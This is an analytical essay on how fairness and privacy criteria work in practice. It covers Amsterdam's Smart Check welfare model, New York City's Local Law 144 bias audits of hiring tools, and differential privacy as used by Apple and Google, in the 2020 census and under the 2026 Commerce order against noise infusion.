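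After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a public notice about the planned pilot, the city assured residents that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also said the model was better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

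The model was still as likely as before to wrongly flag men. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, as did the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, but the theorem about conflicting criteria doesn't apply to the measure Amsterdam chose. A model that flags 20% of each group, and is wrong about 40% of those flags, has equal false positive shares (8% of each group) and equal false discovery rates (40%) even if base rates differ.

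### The pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also caused more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project.

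The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It says the pilot ran from April to August. It also reports that, in the final evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same period to compare it with.

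### Which causes the data can separate

The number of investigations is the easiest failure to explain. A model that learns from data in which half the cases merit investigation will overestimate the risk in a population where few do. If the true share is 7%, and the features are equally informative in both populations, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.93 to flag only people who were more likely than not to merit investigation. Lighthouse Reports agrees that the cutoff was probably too low and thinks the city could easily have raised it. But a low cutoff doesn't obviously explain why the bias reversed. A different cutoff might have changed the gaps between groups, but totals recorded at a single cutoff aren't enough to determine by how much.

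The effect of reweighting is also fairly clear, because the reporters had totals for the same applications from the model before and after reweighting. Reweighting nearly closed the nationality gap but widened the gap for parents. It doesn't explain the bias against women, because the reweighted model still disadvantaged men on the earlier applications, so something else must have changed between the test and the pilot.

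Different people may have applied in 2023, or investigators may have applied different standards. A false positive is someone whom an investigator clears, so a more lenient investigator produces more false positives even if the model stays the same. The pilot's bias was in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it. To separate the two causes, researchers would need individual records and, ideally, a second investigator's opinion on the same cases, but data protection law prevented the city from sharing the records.

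A third possibility is that the gap arose by chance. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, a relative gap of 22%. If the underlying error rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Rates of 33% and 27% would give the same relative gap, but one that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. So the 22% figure alone isn't enough to establish that the model was biased against women.

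The audit also required the reporters to trust the city's totals, although they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall pattern was the same.

### Whether the criterion did its job

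A defender of the criterion could argue that it worked, because the city kept measuring, found the new gaps and stopped the system after a few months. Groot Wassink had required that the system not discriminate unintentionally, and nobody could show with certainty that it met this requirement. The measurements also revealed a bias in the caseworkers' decisions.

This is a good defence of measuring a system in use and being willing to stop it, but a weaker one of the test that came before the pilot. The test result gave officials the confidence to let the model screen real applicants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." Later measurements could also reveal only the gaps that somebody looked for. The city never checked whether the model treated parents differently, and the reporters found that it did.

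Stopping the pilot didn't make the process fair either, because applications went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own figures were biased against the same two groups as the model in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center feature's reporters that this troubled him.

The strongest critics objected mainly to the screening itself, not to unequal error rates. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some features, such as age, but in March 2022 it still called for the project to end. It argued that screening every applicant's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection would apply even if the model spread wrongful investigations evenly.

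One city's experience can't show how often criteria fail in this way. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still scarce.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City requires a fairness measurement by law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

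impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 60 of 200 white applicants (30%) and 21 of 100 black applicants (21%), the ratio for black applicants is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7. That is below the 80% threshold in US employment guidelines, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish this ratio and continue to use the tool.

The ratio is easy to calculate because, as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) notes, nobody has to know which applicants were qualified. For the same reason, it can't show whether the tool judged them accurately. A tool that picks the best men and a random selection of women has a ratio of 1 if it picks the same share of each group.

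For tools that give scores, the audit compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above it, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's. The rules also leave unclear whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

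### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 audits the researchers could find from the law's first 16 months, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* (2024) had found only nine such ratios among 386 (2.3%). The two results are closer than they look, because the 53% is a share of audits, not of ratios, and a full audit can report 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations). If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

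Many of the ratios are unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation leaves those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing from the figures and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

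Suppose a tool selects half the men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.8. If another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

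Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies, so an audit may contain little or no information about the employer that publishes it. When there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data". Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their results showed nothing about the tool.

Companies nevertheless presented the results as reassurance. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

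### Disclosure and enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The search and its follow-up turned up only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

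An employer with a bad result also has a reason to hide it. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. The published ratios may therefore be better, on the whole, than the ratios for all the tools in use.

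The city did little to counter this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency found one problem when it checked 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the agency also made little use of technical help available from another city office.

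The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a stated interest in algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies to expect tougher enforcement. Tougher enforcement may lead more employers to publish audits, but a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 would still comply with Local Law 144. Other discrimination laws might forbid its use. Illinois has taken a more direct approach, and since January 2026 its civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

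## Differential privacy in use and what people think it promises

The definition of differential privacy sets no maximum for ε, just as New York's law requires employers to publish an impact ratio but sets no minimum for it. An organisation that adopts differential privacy has to choose ε, decide what counts as one record and decide how often to collect or publish data. It can make all of these choices badly and still truthfully say that it uses differential privacy.

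### Apple's daily allowance

In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to learn things such as which emojis people type. It chose the *local* form, in which each device adds noise before sending anything, so Apple never receives the exact data. In the *central* form, an organisation collects exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes.

In the simplest local method, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore say "yes" 75% of the time, and people whose true answer is no say "yes" 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 40% of a large group say "yes", the true share must be about 30%, but no single answer reveals much about the person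 who gave it.

That changes if the same person answers again every day with new coin tosses. After 11 days, the majority of their answers matches the truth about 97% of the time.

Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined Apple's code and the data it sent. Each submission had an ε of 1 or 2, but a device could make several submissions a day. For the four kinds of data Apple had first announced, the daily total could reach 16. The allowance was renewed every day, so the total could reach 480 after a month. Even one day at ε = 16 allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of nearly nine million depending on the user's data.

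These are upper limits on what Apple could learn. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that September that Apple rejected the calculation. Apple said that the researchers had added up losses for unrelated kinds of data, which it never combines, and that it discards identifiers such as IP addresses and builds no profiles of people over time. If so, nobody at Apple can link one person's 11 answers. But users have to take Apple's word for this, and the main attraction of local differential privacy is that they shouldn't need to trust the company.

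### The same ε for different things

Apple later published its settings in a *Differential Privacy Overview*. Google has reported figures for its Gboard keyboard in McMahan and Thakurta's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) and later posts. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports figures for a Google language model. Hod and Canetti (2024) describe a release of Israel's birth records. The table leaves out δ, which is very small wherever these systems use it.

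| System | ε | What counts as one record |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 2 | A passage of 1,024 tokens |
| Apple's emoji statistics | 4 | One day's submission from a device |
| Gboard's Spanish word prediction | 8.9 | Everything one device contributed to training |
| Israel's birth records for 2014 | 9.98 | One birth |
| US census data for redistricting, 2020 | 19.61 | One person or one home |

VaultGemma has the strongest guarantee by ε alone, but that guarantee covers only about 750 words at a time. If the training data contains five passages by one person, the formula for groups of records raises that person's ε to 10, which is worse than Gboard's. A blogger with 100 passages has an ε of 200. Gboard's ε stays at 8.9 however much someone types, while Apple's rises from 4 to 28 after a week of daily submissions.

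Developers could truthfully advertise ε = 2 for two language models even if one protects everything a person wrote and the other protects only a page or two of it. Google acknowledges this limit, explaining that VaultGemma can still reveal a fact that appears in many passages.

### The 2020 census

US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish data from which anyone could identify a person's answers. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges details between randomly chosen records. The Bureau then tested its 2010 tables by reconstructing individual records from the published totals and matching them with other data. It found that it could reidentify more than 52 million people, a figure cited in the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

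The demographers Ruggles and Van Riper objected in 2021 that the Bureau had not compared this attack with guessing, and estimated that most of its matches on age and sex would have occurred by chance. Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, and his colleagues responded in 2023 by looking at people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one on their block. Guessing the most common one is always wrong for these people, but the attack was right 95% of the time for 3.4 million of them. This is a good answer, because the people who stand out most also have the most reason to want protection.

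The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after trying several alternatives. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that, of the methods that stopped the attack, differential privacy kept the statistics most useful. The Bureau released several sets of trial data, the first with an ε of 6 and some later ones with 4.5. Many users complained about the errors, and in June 2021 the Bureau settled on an ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data.

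A value that high guarantees almost nothing by itself. Desfontaines, who defends the Bureau's decision, writes that the Bureau chose the settings to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, rather than to provide a strong provable guarantee. If so, confidence that people are safe must come mainly from experiments with attacks.

Even such a weak guarantee required noticeable noise because the Bureau had to divide ε among many tables and several levels of geography, from the nation down to the city block. As a simplified example, an ε of 20 divided equally among 100 counts leaves 0.2 for each, which means an average error of about 5. That is trivial in a city of 100,000 people but not in a hamlet of 30. The Bureau also adjusted the results so that no count was negative. This tends to push the smallest counts up, because a true count of zero can only stay the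 same or rise.

A reader commenting on *An American privacy emergency*, by Dwork and six other researchers, doubted that 17 Native Americans live in Kiryas Joel, a village of Hasidic Jews in New York State, as the 2020 census figures show. The reader could not tell whether the number came from noise, a data-entry error or 17 real people. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose blog carried the piece, conceded that differential privacy can produce absurd results, such as a few dozen residents on the island where the Statue of Liberty stands.

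The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine each state's seats in Congress, but Alabama still sued to stop the method from being used for redistricting. The case was eventually dropped, and mapmakers across the country used the noisy data (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*).

Swapping had also changed the data at random, for three censuses, but drew far less protest. Desfontaines suggests that differential privacy drew more partly because it made the inaccuracies impossible to ignore. Openness about the noise is an advantage of differential privacy, since researchers can allow for errors whose size they know, but in this case it also somewhat reduced public trust in the Bureau.

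The choice between 4.5 and 19.61 depended on how much disclosure was tolerable in return for better local figures, which mathematics alone could not determine. In *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, Nick Hart (2026) argues that Bureau staff long presented this policy decision as a technical matter. Hart heads the Data Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the use of public data. His criticism seems fair, and it applies to any criterion with an adjustable threshold. People who would have accepted a political compromise may feel deceived if they are told it was a calculation.

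### The order against noise

On 4 June 2026 politicians took over the decision. The Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, prohibits the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) from publishing anything that uses "noise infusion", which it defines as changing a dataset by adding random values. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges), and may use suppression (leaving figures out) as a last resort. They still have a legal duty of confidentiality.

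The order's main stated aims are accuracy and objectivity. According to Michigan Public, a department spokesperson told reporters that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. Supporters also consider the older methods easier to understand, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*. This view has some merit, because a reader can see that a figure is missing or rounded.

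Dwork and the other signatories, who include Abowd, reply that coarsening loses detail and may still fail to protect anyone. They imagine a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. No published figure may describe a single company, so the agency publishes only totals for pairs. With invented numbers of employees, the county might look like this:

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
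|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| South Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Published total | 42 | 13 | |

These four totals don't reveal the individual figures. For example, 31, 7, 11 and 6 would fit them equally well. But suppose that the agency also publishes a total for companies listed on the stock market, which happen to be the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. That total is 35. Anyone can now calculate

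North Bend brewery = (42 + 35 − 17)/2 = 30

and then work out the other three. Each total seemed safe by itself, and the fifth one exposed all four companies. Random noise in each total would leave only an approximate answer.

In this example, the agency could withhold the fifth total, so Dwork and colleagues go too far in concluding that the problem "can't be fixed". But somebody would first have to notice the problem among millions of published figures, and users would lose every figure withheld. Differential privacy tracks the combined privacy loss from all the figures, and Nick Hart lists what will replace that tracking among the questions the Bureau has yet to answer.

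Coarsened figures are not necessarily more accurate than figures with added noise, as the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) points out. Rounding to the nearest 10 changes a count by 2.5 on average, while noise at ε = 1 changes it by about 1. Noise compares less favourably when ε has to cover many counts, as it did in the census. Rounding can also reveal private information. If an attacker knows of 14 people with a disease in some town and wants to know whether a fifteenth has it, a published figure of 20 reveals that the person does, and 10 reveals that they don't.

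The line between the permitted and forbidden methods is hard to draw. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* counts swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. Yet Nick Hart reports that the Bureau still allows random rounding for some products, with case-by-case approval, but not for the 2030 census. Random rounding could change a count of 7 to 5 or 10, which looks a lot like adding a random value.

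Dwork and colleagues also think the order's real purpose is political. They quote a think tank close to the administration that complained that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. The department has not given this as a reason. Its stated complaint was about accuracy and public confidence, which a proof that differential privacy limits disclosure could not address.

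In April, *Noise Infusion at BEA* (Bockrath and Yorgason, 2026) set out the BEA's plan to start replacing suppression with noise that summer. After the order, the BEA had to change its plan. It adopted grouping and rounding instead, and said that this would let it publish more data. It may well publish more than it did with suppression, but that doesn't show that users will get more than they would have under the April plan.

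The order was still in force in early December 2026. Its first prominent effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, the main yearly source of local statistics on income, housing and other topics. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, complained about the delay in September, and the Census Bureau (2026) set publication for 29 October. The figures released that day were the survey's first under the new policy, according to a notice shared by Census State Data Centers (2026). The Bureau says the survey will comply fully by 2029 and that it will publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Its leaders have said that no product will be discontinued, but some may lose detail for small places, where the privacy risk and the complaints about noise were greatest.

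### What people expect

Most people who hand over their data will never see an ε, only a sentence or two about differential privacy in an app or a news story. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 such descriptions from companies, government agencies, news outlets and academic papers. They found six main themes and wrote a typical description for each.

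They then surveyed 2,424 people across two surveys. Each person imagined one of two situations. In the first, a friend asks a bank employee to share their salary with a campaign for pay transparency. In the second, a doctor asks a patient to share medical records with a research charity. In the first survey, the researchers told people how likely various leaks were and asked whether they would share. In the second survey, most people read one of the six descriptions, while a control group read nothing about protection. The researchers asked them who might get hold of the information and whether they would share it.

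People cared about the leaks that differential privacy can prevent, and were more willing to share when those leaks could not happen. The descriptions also made people expect more protection, but which kind they expected depended on the description. Nobody had told them whether the system was local or central, and many of their expectations are true of only one form. For example, someone who reads that differential privacy protects their medical records might conclude that a hacker who breaks into the charity's database will learn little. That is true if each patient's device added the noise, but if the charity holds exact records and adds noise only to its published results, the hacker gets the exact records.

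This is false assurance even when the software works perfectly and ε is small. The survey didn't measure how often this false assurance occurs in practice. But central systems, such as those of the Census Bureau and Uber, are common, so a reader who expects protection from hackers or the organisation's own analysts will often be wrong.

None of the descriptions made people more willing to share. Cummings and colleagues suggest that few people happened to read a description that addressed the leak they were worried about. An earlier study by Xiong and colleagues found that promising differential privacy did increase willingness. However, they showed the description again to participants who misunderstood it and excluded those who still got it wrong, so the result applies more to people who have been taught what the promise means. Cummings and colleagues recruited their respondents on Amazon's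 Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which represents older and less educated Americans poorly. The respondents' choices were also hypothetical, although the researchers cite evidence that such surveys predict real behaviour fairly well.

### Labels and guidelines

One remedy is a standard label, like the ones on food. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts from ten organisations about what the label should contain. The experts largely agreed that it must give ε, δ and the unit of privacy. Some would add other facts, including whether the system is local or central. Stating that would correct the mistake about hackers.

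Even specialists need this information. Dibia and colleagues describe a data release whose creators stated its unit of privacy so confusingly that other researchers thought the guarantee was weaker than claimed. The creators had to publish a clarification.

The experts agreed less about what counts as a normal value for some of the numbers. This is a serious gap because a privacy label, like a food label, is useful mainly to people who know roughly how much is too much. A label reading "ε = 8.9, per device" would let a specialist compare Gboard with another keyboard, but most users could not tell from it whether to worry. Dibia and colleagues designed their study with technical readers in mind and left the public for later research. Earlier attempts to explain differential privacy to the public have had mixed results. Comparing noise to a blurred photograph helps people understand the idea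 but can also mislead them, and people who are weak with numbers struggle even with simplified risk figures.

NIST's 2025 guidelines, SP 800-226, are meant for people who have to judge a vendor's claim of differential privacy. They arrange what to check in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top, the algorithms and whether the software implements them correctly in the middle, and the security of the raw data and who has access to it at the bottom. Each level depends on the ones beneath it. If a hospital published statistics at ε = 0.1 for each patient but left the original records on an unprotected server, the guarantee about the statistics would still be true, but anyone could read the records.

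The guidelines and the interviews support similar conclusions, although they are not fully independent, since Joseph Near worked on both. The pyramid is more useful than a label for finding a gap because it covers things that ε doesn't measure. But an evaluator can check only what an organisation discloses, and Dibia and colleagues report that organisations often don't fully disclose even the numbers at the top of the pyramid.
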